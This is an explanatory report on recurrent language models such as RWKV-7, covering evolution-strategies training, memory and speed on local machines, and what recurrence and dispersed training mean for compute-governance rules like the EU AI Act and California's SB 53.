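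So fine-tuning works with estimates that are almost entirely noise, and halving their squared error hardly matters. A plausible explanation is that most of the noise changes a trained model in ways that barely affect its answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* similarly reports that large changes to the parameters can leave most of a model's behavior unchanged, and that larger models need fewer trials per update. A model at the start of pretraining has no trained abilities to build on, and for the integer network the number of trials mattered a great deal.

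### Transformers and later attempts

Evolution strategies also work on transformers. All of Kaya and Hashemi's models were transformers, and Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune one, Qwen3-4B, raising its average score across five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%. Other researchers had reported the same average for reinforcement learning with a similar setup. A transformer's KV cache limits how many trials fit on a GPU, but the scores that workers exchange are as small as with a recurrent model. The saving in communication therefore comes from the training method, as it does with DiLoCo.

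These experiments also haven't tested the saving in communication over slow links. The largest pretraining population ran on a single GPU, and Kaya and Hashemi used one or two GPUs per run. Sarkar and colleagues' software for large transformers computes the update in one place and sends all the new parameters to the other GPUs over fast connections, instead of having every worker rebuild the update. That was convenient in a data centre, but it gives up the saving in communication that matters for distant machines.

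Most later work on language models is also about fine-tuning. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026) reports results competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and gains on Sudoku and the ARC-AGI puzzles. Findings on side effects differ. *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that the method changes more parameters than GRPO, and by larger amounts, and links this to a loss of earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that such large changes don't necessarily cause forgetting.

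Pretraining has had less attention. The EGGROLL project's web page, also titled *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, described the work as "an early research checkpoint" and invited others to make pretraining with integers more efficient. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applied EGGROLL to networks whose units communicate in pulses, not to language models. Neither Sarkar and colleagues nor Kaya and Hashemi pretrained a large language model without gradients. Every large model they fine-tuned, including RWKV-7, had been pretrained with gradients and the communication that requires.

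## What recurrence gains when a model runs on a local machine

A language model that runs on one laptop or phone exchanges no data with other machines, so its speed depends mainly on the machine's own memory. To generate each token, the processor reads the model's weights and whatever the model has stored about the text so far. The memory has to be large enough to hold both and fast enough to deliver both for every token. A recurrent architecture reduces only the amount stored about the text, not the size of the weights.

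### Weights and the memory of the text

The example model's weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. Programs for local use usually round them to about 4 bits, which reduces the total to 3.5 GB. The state takes up 16.8 MB however long the text is. RWKV's formula for versions 5 and 6, 66 × width × layers, gives 17.3 MB because it also includes the vectors that the token shift carries from the previous token.

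A transformer of the same shape has a KV cache of 17.2 GB at 32,768 tokens, or 4.3 GB if its heads share keys and values that are 1,024 wide. The table adds the 4-bit weights and gives the highest possible speed on an RTX 4090, a home graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The card reads 1,008 GB per second, so a model that reads 3.5 GB per token can't exceed about 288 tokens per second. The recurrent model's limit is slightly lower because it also reads its state and writes it back.

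| Text so far | Recurrent model | Transformer, shared keys and values | Transformer, full keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 3.5 GB, 285 tokens/s | 3.6 GB, 277 tokens/s | 4.0 GB, 250 tokens/s |
| 32,768 tokens | 3.5 GB, 285 tokens/s | 7.8 GB, 129 tokens/s | 20.7 GB, 49 tokens/s |
| 131,072 tokens | 3.5 GB, 285 tokens/s | 20.7 GB, 49 tokens/s | 72.2 GB, doesn't fit |

For a short question and answer, a recurrent model is about 3% faster than a transformer with shared keys and values. At 131,072 tokens, it could be almost six times as fast. The transformer's cache becomes larger than its rounded weights at about 27,000 tokens. With 16-bit weights, this would happen only at about 107,000 tokens, so rounding the weights increases the speed advantage of recurrence.

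*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports the same problem on real devices. Even with 4-bit weights, the transformer Llama-3.1-8B ran out of memory on all but short texts, and models with a billion or more parameters quickly used up the available memory on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The paper's remedy is a smaller transformer. Its 140-million-parameter model ran more than four times as fast as Llama-3.2-1B.

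On the smallest devices, the weights are the main obstacle for recurrent models too. *RWKV-Lite* (2024) calls RWKV models "as parameter-heavy as transformer models" and says a 1.5-billion-parameter version needs about 4 GB of memory, too much for wearables and cheap phones. It also cites a report that a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model generated 16.39 tokens per second on Arm Cortex-A76 processors, compared with "several" for Llama-7B. On a short text, both models read about the same amount of data per token, so recurrence can't explain much of that gap. Differences in software or rounding are more likely causes.

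### Speed, memory and energy in tests

Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*. They ran small models with 16-bit weights, one text at a time, on an RTX 4090 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the RTX 4090 results. Its models have 0.5 to 0.8 billion parameters, except in the processing-time row, where they have 1.3 to 1.5 billion.

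| | Qwen2.5 (transformer) | Mamba-2 (recurrent) | Falcon-H1 (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt that fits | 57,000 tokens | 220,000 tokens | 164,000 tokens |
| Time to process 57,000 tokens | 8.24 s | 1.35 s | 2.95 s |
| Energy at 57,000 tokens | 1,492 J | 370 J | 613 J |
| Relative throughput after 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2.64 | 1.54 |

On short texts, however, the transformer did better. It processed prompts up to 1.9 times as fast as Mamba-2 and used the least energy below about 16,000 tokens. It was also faster at generating up to 8,192 tokens after a 1,024-token prompt, taking 7.6 milliseconds per token compared with Mamba-2's 10.4.

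These times reflect the software more than either architecture. The transformer's weights take up 942 MB, which the card can read in less than a millisecond. In another of their tests, the same Mamba-2 model needed only 2.28 milliseconds per token, even with a much longer prompt.

The memory limits also depend partly on software. At 57,000 tokens, the small Qwen model's cache took up only about 0.7 GB of the card's 24 GB. Most of the rest went to activations, because the program processed the whole prompt at once. When Mitra and colleagues switched to vLLM, which splits the prompt into chunks, the transformer's limit rose to 81,000 tokens. The differences in time and energy are better evidence for recurrence, since they grow with the length of the text as the theory predicts. On the Jetson board, only the recurrent and hybrid models could process more than 16,000 tokens.

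No published test appears to compare RWKV-7 with a similar transformer on a phone or laptop. The nearest evidence is the H100 test by Peng and colleagues, in which the sequence-mixing step of one RWKV-7 layer took 7.9 milliseconds for eight texts of 16,000 tokens when the program stored no states for training. Attention took 33.9 milliseconds. But the layer's large matrix multiplications would take at least 53 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so a whole RWKV-7 layer would run at most about 1.4 times as fast as a transformer layer.

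Tests on phones mostly cover transformers, and they suggest how much a recurrent model could improve:

- **Speed.** *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running models on phones, found that writing speed fell by about 7 to 8% for every 1,000 tokens of text. It also fell as the phone warmed up. A recurrent model should avoid the slowdown from longer texts, but it would still heat the phone by reading its weights.
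- **Battery.** On a Galaxy S24, 1,000 tokens used about 0.1% of the battery with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, according to *MobileRAG* (2025). Energy use thus grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which recurrence doesn't reduce.
- **Short tasks.** *StepX-Edge* (2026) presents a 0.9-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots. With 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, it wrote about 98 tokens per second on a recent phone chip and used 1.4 GB of memory at most. Its prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long, so a recurrent model would have saved little.

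### One user and many users

The RWKV website advertises more than 10,250 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on an RTX 5090, a newer card for home computers. That speed is the total for 960 texts generated at once, so each text grew by about 11 tokens per second. A single user generating one text would get more than 11 tokens per second, but at most about 124, because the card has to read all 14.4 GB of weights for each token and reads about 1,792 GB per second.

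Generating many texts together is efficient because the card reads the weights once and uses them for all 960. Recurrence helps a great deal because the 960 states take up 16.1 GB and just fit beside the weights in the card's 32 GB. In the same space, a transformer with shared keys and values could hold only 128 tokens of each text. This mostly benefits companies that serve many customers, though it would also help someone who runs many agents on one computer.

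With so many texts, reading and writing the 960 states moves 32 GB per step, more than twice as much as reading the weights. In *ReplaySSM*, Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026) found that the states also slow down hybrids. When an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters generated 256 texts at once, updating the states took more time than any other operation until the texts reached about 100,000 tokens.

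Their method avoids writing the state after every token. It keeps an older copy, S_c, and a short list of the keys and values that have arrived since. For a layer with decay but no delta rule, the current output is

o_t = g S_c q_t + Σ g_j v_j (k_j · q_t)

where g and g_j are the decay that has built up since the copy and since each listed token. The program can compute this without forming the new state. After 16 tokens it adds the list to the state, saves the result and starts a new list. A variant works for the delta rule.

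This roughly halves the data moved for the states. Four hybrid models generated tokens 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast when processing 256 texts at once, but their speed changed by only a few percent with a single text. For the example model with 4-bit weights, the state accounts for less than 1% of the data moved per token, so halving it would gain a local user almost nothing.

The list of recent inputs may also help local users by making speculative decoding easier. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the processor reads the large model's weights once for several tokens. If the large model rejects a guess, the program must undo that guess's effect on the model's memory. With a transformer, the program deletes the last cache entries, but a recurrent model has already mixed the guess into its state. According to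 RWKV's model card, speculative decoding therefore requires saved copies of earlier states. With ReplaySSM, the program drops the rejected tokens from the list.

Saving copies of the state slows servers down. When two models with about 120 billion parameters generated 512 texts at once, ReplaySSM was 1.85 and 2.10 times as fast as speculative decoding with saved copies. For one user, four copies of the example model's state take up only 67 MB, so a local machine would have room to save them.

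### Storing the state at low precision

Rounding a KV cache is safer than rounding a recurrent state because a program rounds each cache entry once and never changes it again. A recurrent state changes with every token, so each update starts from rounded values and adds a new rounding error.

Small updates can even disappear. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a layer adds 0.003 to a stored 1, the result rounds back to 1, so a thousand such additions leave it at 1. Stochastic rounding corrects this on average by rounding up to 1.0078 in 38% of cases and down to 1 in the rest, but it adds random errors that persist through later updates.

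Liou and colleagues keep two copies of the state to stop errors from building up. At most steps, the program computes the output from a low-precision copy. Every 16 tokens, it updates a more precise copy and derives a new low-precision one from it. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a 32-bit state, in percentage points, averaged over four hybrid models.

| Storage of the state | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Hardest MATH problems |
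|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit copy | −0.09 | −2.02 | 0.00 |
| One 8-bit copy | −0.24 | −1.05 | +0.01 |
| One 4-bit copy | −5.88 | −13.05 | −10.92 |
| 4-bit copy for reading, 16-bit for updates | −0.15 | −2.36 | −0.10 |
| 4-bit copy for reading, 8-bit for updates | −0.40 | −1.77 | −0.38 |

With a single 4-bit copy, accuracy fell mostly on long answers. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that the 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model answered at greatest length, typically 61,000 tokens, it fell by 28.2 points. A 4-bit copy with 8-bit updates reduced the loss to 3.4 points. All these versions round the state only once every 16 tokens, so a program that rounds after every token could do worse.

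The models behind these averages also differed widely. With the single 4-bit copy, a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model lost 41.7 points on the MATH problems, while a Qwen3.5 model of the same size lost 1.7. The Nvidia model uses Mamba-2 layers and the Qwen model uses Gated DeltaNet, which has the delta rule. RWKV-7 also uses a form of the delta rule, so it might lose little too, but the experiments did not include it. Peng and colleagues describe RWKV-7's state update as sensitive to numerical precision, and they trained their main models with a slower program that does this calculation in 32 bits.

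A single user can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the state at 32 bits per number. The example model's state then takes up 33.6 MB, and rounding it to 4 bits would save only 29 MB on a machine that already holds 3.5 GB of weights. Rounding saves much more memory on a server that holds hundreds of states.

### How transformers reduce the cache

Transformer developers can shrink the cache in several ways, which can be combined. The table applies some of these methods to the example model. In the rows with windows or recurrent layers, 8 of the 32 layers keep full attention.

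| What the model keeps of the text | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full keys and values | 17.2 GB | 68.7 GB |
| Shared keys and values | 4.3 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Shared, at 8 bits | 2.1 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Shared, at 8 bits, with 512-token windows in 24 layers | 0.56 GB | 2.2 GB |
| Shared, at 8 bits, with 24 recurrent layers | 0.55 GB | 2.2 GB |
| State only | 0.017 GB | 0.017 GB |

These options are already in use. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library, added an 8-bit cache in October 2026. The same release also included Flint, a model whose layers mostly attend to the current token and the previous 512.

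With all three measures, the transformer's cache at 32,768 tokens is less than a sixth the size of its 4-bit weights. A purely recurrent model would read only about 13% less data per token than the transformer, and it would lose the exact recall that the attention layers provide. At 131,072 tokens, it would read about 38% less.

Windows and recurrent layers save nearly the same amount of memory, so the choice between them depends on quality.

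Stronger compression can bring a cache close to the size of a recurrent state. *H1B-KV* (2025) reduced the cache of a 7-billion-parameter transformer at about 8,000 tokens from 4.3 GB to 58.7 MB, only three and a half times the size of the example model's state. With the smaller cache, the transformer ran 2.8 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and used 60% less energy per token. The cache still grows with the text, and would reach about 235 MB at 32,768 tokens. The paper reports that perplexity stayed close to the original's, but a model can lose recall without much change in perplexity, as happens with recurrent models.

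Sharing keys and values matters for hybrids as well. The hybrid Zamba2 doesn't share them, and in Mitra and colleagues' tests it ran out of memory beyond 49,000 tokens, earlier than the smaller Qwen2.5 transformer did.

### Software for recurrent models

RWKV-7 runs in llama.cpp, a popular program for using language models on ordinary computers. Sophia added it in the code contribution *llama* and had to write a new operation for its state update. A new transformer can often reuse attention code that developers have tuned for years, but a new recurrent design usually needs its own code for each kind of processor.

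The difficulty is greater on phones, where chips differ more. MollySophia lists several back ends as supported or planned for *rwkv-mobile*, a program for running RWKV on phones. They include llama.cpp for ordinary processors and one for Qualcomm's AI chips. Another works with most PC graphics cards but not with Qualcomm's graphics driver. The RWKV project also offers apps for Android, iOS, Windows, Mac and Linux.

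Loading RWKV's August 2026 model directly in Hugging Face's library requires version 5.15 or later, according to its model card. The optimised code covers only certain chips and settings, and the program falls back to slower general code on others. Hybrid models from large companies should improve software support for recurrent layers in general. For example, the library's October release reworked how it stores the states of linear-attention layers. But RWKV-7 can't use all of that work because its update rule differs from Gated DeltaNet's.

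Small states are also easier to save and share. After processing a document of 100,000 tokens, a program could save the example model's state as a 16.8 MB file and avoid processing the document again later. A transformer's shared cache for the same document would take up 13.1 GB. RWKV users also exchange specially trained starting states, which change the style or format of a model's answers without changing its weights.

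### A mostly recurrent model that is too large

Kimi K3 is mostly recurrent but far too large for a home computer. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB, and holding them would take 59 RTX 4090 cards.

The recurrent layers hardly change this total. With attention in every layer, K3's weights and cache would take up about 1.51 TB after a million tokens. The recurrent layers reduce that by about 5%, to 1.43 TB.

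K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so a computer that kept the weights on one could need more than seven seconds per token. Kimi Linear, which has nearly the same mix of layers, is more realistic to run locally. Its 48 billion parameters take up 24 GB at 4 bits each, which fits in a laptop with 32 GB of memory. It reads about 1.5 GB of them per token.

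## What these models would mean for monitoring large training runs

Overseers look for the chips, electricity and money that a large training run consumes, and laws single out models by the number of operations used to train them. Researchers call this approach compute governance. Recurrent models would make it harder only if they changed one of these signals or let developers do without it. A satellite photograph of a data centre, for example, doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a transformer or a recurrent model.

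### What overseers can observe

Computing power is convenient to regulate because governments can detect it, measure it and deny it to someone, and because a few actors control most of it, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), drawing on earlier work.

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. In mid-2025 the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Epoch AI, a research institute, maps large data centres from satellite images and permits. It estimates that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a cost of $35 billion. Epoch AI can also estimate the size of sites in China, even though it has no power to inspect any site. A November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work* puts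 a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from only five companies, including Google and Amazon, which are also among the largest owners. Many leading developers rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so their cloud suppliers have records of that use.

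Public tracking of AI chips is incomplete because the sites Epoch AI has mapped hold a minority of the world's AI chips, its figures for China exclude smuggled chips, and it can't match a significant minority of all chips to a named owner. A government can demand sales and cloud records that Epoch AI never sees, but only from companies under its jurisdiction.

### Reporting duties tied to FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and may therefore pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company training it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the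 threshold as posing systemic risks if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find in using the models internally. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

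The table compares the thresholds with some training runs. The totals for RWKV-7, Covenant-72B and Qwen2.5-72B assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7, 2.9 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ |
| xAI's Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

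Both thresholds may change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The EU amended the Act in May, but to deal with other problems, such as missing standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to revise the state law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

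More models also mean more work for regulators. Grok-3, the first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people.

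Neither threshold depends on a model's architecture or on how its chips are linked. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would pass the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, regardless of how many of its layers were recurrent. The 7-billion-parameter example model would need about 240 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Qwen2.5 used. But both laws rely on developers to count and report their own operations, so physical signals matter mainly for finding developers who don't.

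### Several sites or many volunteers

Kryś, Sharma and Egan worry that low-communication methods such as DiLoCo will weaken those signals. They ask policymakers to distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates a run across distant data centres, and decentralised training, in which a community pools its chips without a central coordinator. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 are examples of distributed training, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect electricity shortages to push more companies towards it. They give INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training, though they note that no run has yet been fully decentralised.

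Both kinds could make a run harder to detect. A developer might divide it among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a large customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it with splitting up payments to avoid money-laundering checks. The developer's legal duties would stay the same, because the thresholds apply to the model's total compute, but a false or missing report would be harder to notice. Traffic between the parts might reveal the run, but cloud companies would have to share information to recognise it, and copies of a model that rarely synchronise produce less traffic.

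*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption that large runs need one visible cluster "increasingly fragile", and warns that such runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if dispersed training keeps growing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of oversight at the point of use, describes dispersed runs in which each site's computation and bandwidth look like those of non-AI work. That is plausible for bandwidth but less so for computation, because these methods are meant to keep expensive AI chips busy nearly all the time.

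Training runs are hard to shut down mainly when they are decentralised. If one company runs five sites, a regulator can order that company to stop. A peer-to-peer network has no such company, and it is built to carry on when machines drop out. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require independent testing during training, but the state would need someone to send such orders to.

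The organisers of existing volunteer runs, including Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis, recruited participants openly and published their results, so the runs could be found without satellites. It is harder to determine who would be responsible for a larger run. Under the AI Act, it is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. This would usually be the organiser. In California, a start-up that organised a run above 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents, but would not have to publish a safety plan unless its revenue passed $500 million.

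The third concern is that dangerous capabilities will spread because more groups could train strong models. This would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. It could limit the power of a few companies, and it could use private data without the owners having to hand it over. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences keep up.

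They also think chips still matter. Low-communication training needs as much computation as before, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement in it themselves. They therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

### Why others expect large runs to stay visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think the fears are overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published on the AI policy news site Transformer, they argue that spreading a run over more buildings doesn't increase the number of companies able to pay for it. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Anyone else would have to rent computing power, and cloud companies already record how much their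 customers use.

On this view, a secret network of smaller sites would face practical obstacles because the sites would still be large, chips are scarce, and laying fibre-optic cable between the sites would be conspicuous. The point about cable is weaker than the others. It holds for ordinary training across sites, and Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. But in simulations, Streaming DiLoCo needed only 1 to 5 gigabits per second between data centres, which existing cables can carry.

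The ownership argument is stronger, and it applies to most distributed training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that would draw ten gigawatts from sites far apart and use about 3.7 million GPUs. Ten one-gigawatt sites would be easier to supply with electricity than one ten-gigawatt site. Distributing training at that scale would change where overseers have to look, but each site would still be about as large as New Carlisle.

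Heim and Pilz's argument is less reassuring about reinforcement learning. The article notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips than pretraining does, so it could reduce the need for big sites and new cables. Ege Erdil, quoted in the article, calls this highly uncertain.

### How far behind are models trained over the internet?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. It compared decentralized runs of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP with Grok 4.

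The ratio has hardly changed since. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, and it took about 1,050 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The actual gap is probably wider, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and developers rarely publish computation totals for newer models. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* presents a later model trained over the internet, which has more parameters than Covenant-72B. If the model uses all of them for every token, it would need about 800 billion tokens of training to exceed Covenant-72B's total computation.

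The gap also shows in what the models can do. *ImportAI 449* described Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

According to Epoch AI, computation in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and expects no catch-up this decade, because of the number of chips that volunteers and small companies can gather. It thinks developers can overcome bandwidth limits. Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, took a different view, telling the publication Transformer that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow.

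Epoch AI estimated how many chips such a network could gather by looking at two earlier ones. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4's generation of models used. Bitcoin's machines are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The lower end is easier to believe. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's total doesn't translate directly to AI, which is a very different kind of work, and Bitcoin's owners bought their machines because the machines earn money.

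Dispersing a training run also increases the computation it needs. Epoch AI extrapolates from the experiments by Charles and colleagues that DiLoCo with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as centralised training to reach the same quality. Those experiments used at most eight copies of the model, so the figure is rough. If it is right, spreading a run very widely would require more chips and electricity, giving overseers more to notice.

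Regulators could face a volunteer-trained model above their computation thresholds well before one reaches the frontier. Covenant-72B is about 21 times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 210 times below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the computation used in these training runs grew 20-fold a year, a successor would pass the EU's threshold in about a year and California's in under two. Recent growth has been much slower, though. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience, which was already under way in mid-2025.

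### Countermeasures and their burdens

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assesses whether developers could use dispersed training to avoid oversight. It recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and cluster thresholds based on memory as well as computing power. Most of the burdens described here are inferred from how such measures would work.

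Chip tracking means recording who owns each AI chip from the time of its sale. It suits an industry with few manufacturers, and it works however a developer arranges the chips. But a register would have to cover a large number of chips. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. The register would also have to cover resales, and it would initially miss the chips that smugglers have already moved. Some companies would have to report to governments that their own government regards as rivals. Extending the register to home graphics cards would affect millions of people who only play games, and the training runs it would catch are tiny so far. Pluralis's run, which used 1,700 of these cards, took about 1/6,000 of the computation set as the EU's threshold.

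Many proposals would make the owners of large clusters register them. A rule that counts only operations per second could miss sites with slower chips. Memory is a useful second measure because methods such as DiLoCo need a full copy of the model at every site. For the example model, that takes 112 GB during training. Each site needs less memory if each machine holds only a few layers, as in Pluralis's run. The main burden would fall on universities, hospitals and companies that own computers with a lot of memory for other reasons. If the threshold were low, many of them would have to register, and the regulator would have to sort through the registrations.

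Auditors could look for large training runs by tracing spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and spending on that scale leaves invoices, loans and electricity bills even if the chips are spread over many buildings. Auditors would need access to commercially sensitive records, and they would often find a run only after it had finished. Ownership can also be hard to trace. Epoch AI notes that developers and outside investors own some data centres jointly, often through companies set up for the purpose.

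Whistleblowing costs a government little and can reveal intentions that satellite images would not. California's SB 53 provides for reports from employees, and from 2027 the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. Whistleblowing works best against an organisation with many staff who know what they are building. A small group, or one in a country that doesn't protect informants, is less likely to be reported.

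Cloud companies could also check who their customers are and what kind of work they run. Heim and Pilz's argument depends on these checks, and they suggest a programme for sharing information so that nobody can divide a run among several providers unnoticed. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought customer checks and workload monitoring were progressing too slowly. Such monitoring also reduces privacy, because it collects information about every large customer to find a few.

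Restricting sales of networking equipment looks less promising than it once did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that the value of such restrictions is "increasingly questionable" now that large training runs can work with a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should instead cover the links inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory. This makes sense because DiLoCo doesn't reduce the traffic among chips that share one copy of a model.

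Mueller, a critic quoted in the same review, makes the most general objection. He calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require control over all of it, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is persuasive for small models, which almost any computer can help to train, but less so for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which still depend on specialised chips from a handful of companies. Overseeing only those runs doesn't require control over all AI computing.

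### What recurrence adds

Kryś and colleagues base their concerns on low-communication algorithms, which work with any architecture. Unless a source is named, the claims below about recurrence are inferences from the traffic and cost figures in earlier sections.

The table shows how three changes to training would affect what overseers can look for. Each column covers one change, with everything else as in ordinary centralised training.

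| Signal | Recurrent layers | DiLoCo and similar methods | Evolution strategies at their present cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Slightly lower | Somewhat higher with many copies | Far higher |
| Chips and electricity overall | About the same | About the same or more | Far more |
| One large site | Usually needed | Several smaller sites will do | Many smaller sites will do |
| Fast links between sites | Needed if there are several | Not needed | Not needed |
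| Fast links within a site | Needed | Needed | Needed unless the model fits on one chip |

Switching to recurrent layers changes almost nothing for monitoring large training runs. It saves about 8% of the arithmetic for the example model with texts of 4,096 tokens, which is too little to move many models below a compute threshold. The developer still has to buy as many chips as before, and the traffic between distant sites stays about the same.

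Evolution strategies, which suit recurrent models, would matter more for monitoring if they needed much less compute. Workers exchange only scores, so sites could pretrain a model together without fast links or the regular bursts of traffic that DiLoCo produces. Workers also don't have to store gradients or the optimiser's averages, so memory would be a weaker basis for registration.

At present, gradient-free pretraining takes so much compute that it would make a training run easier to notice. At the 22,000-fold ratio in Sarkar and colleagues' largest pretraining experiment, a model like the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 would take 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train instead of 10²³, more than four times as much as Grok 4. The ratio comes from a tiny network and an extreme setting, so it isn't a forecast for larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would bring that small model up to the EU's threshold.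 Gradient-free pretraining would help someone avoid notice only if it took little more compute than training with gradients.

Recurrence is more likely to have an effect in reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part in INTELLECT-2, and those generating attempts at problems used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. A recurrent model's small state would let machines with limited memory contribute more, which might widen the range of useful volunteers. The model would still need to be pretrained first, and under SB 53 the computation for reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold.

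Developers can also obtain a recurrent model without a large training run of their own. Goldstein and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-72B with about 26,000 times less computation than its original training took. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so this conversion would fall far below the threshold. SB 53 counts the original run when it classifies the model, but its definition of a frontier developer appears to cover only someone who uses enough computation themselves to meet the threshold for a frontier model. The same is true of anyone who fine-tunes a transformer with little computation.

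Recurrence probably matters most for oversight after training ends. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies that no register of training clusters will record. Running copies on long texts, and on many texts at once, is easier with a recurrent model. One home graphics card could run hundreds of agents at once with a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments have a point of control because even open-weight models need specialised clusters to run at scale, but this argument is weaker for small recurrent models.

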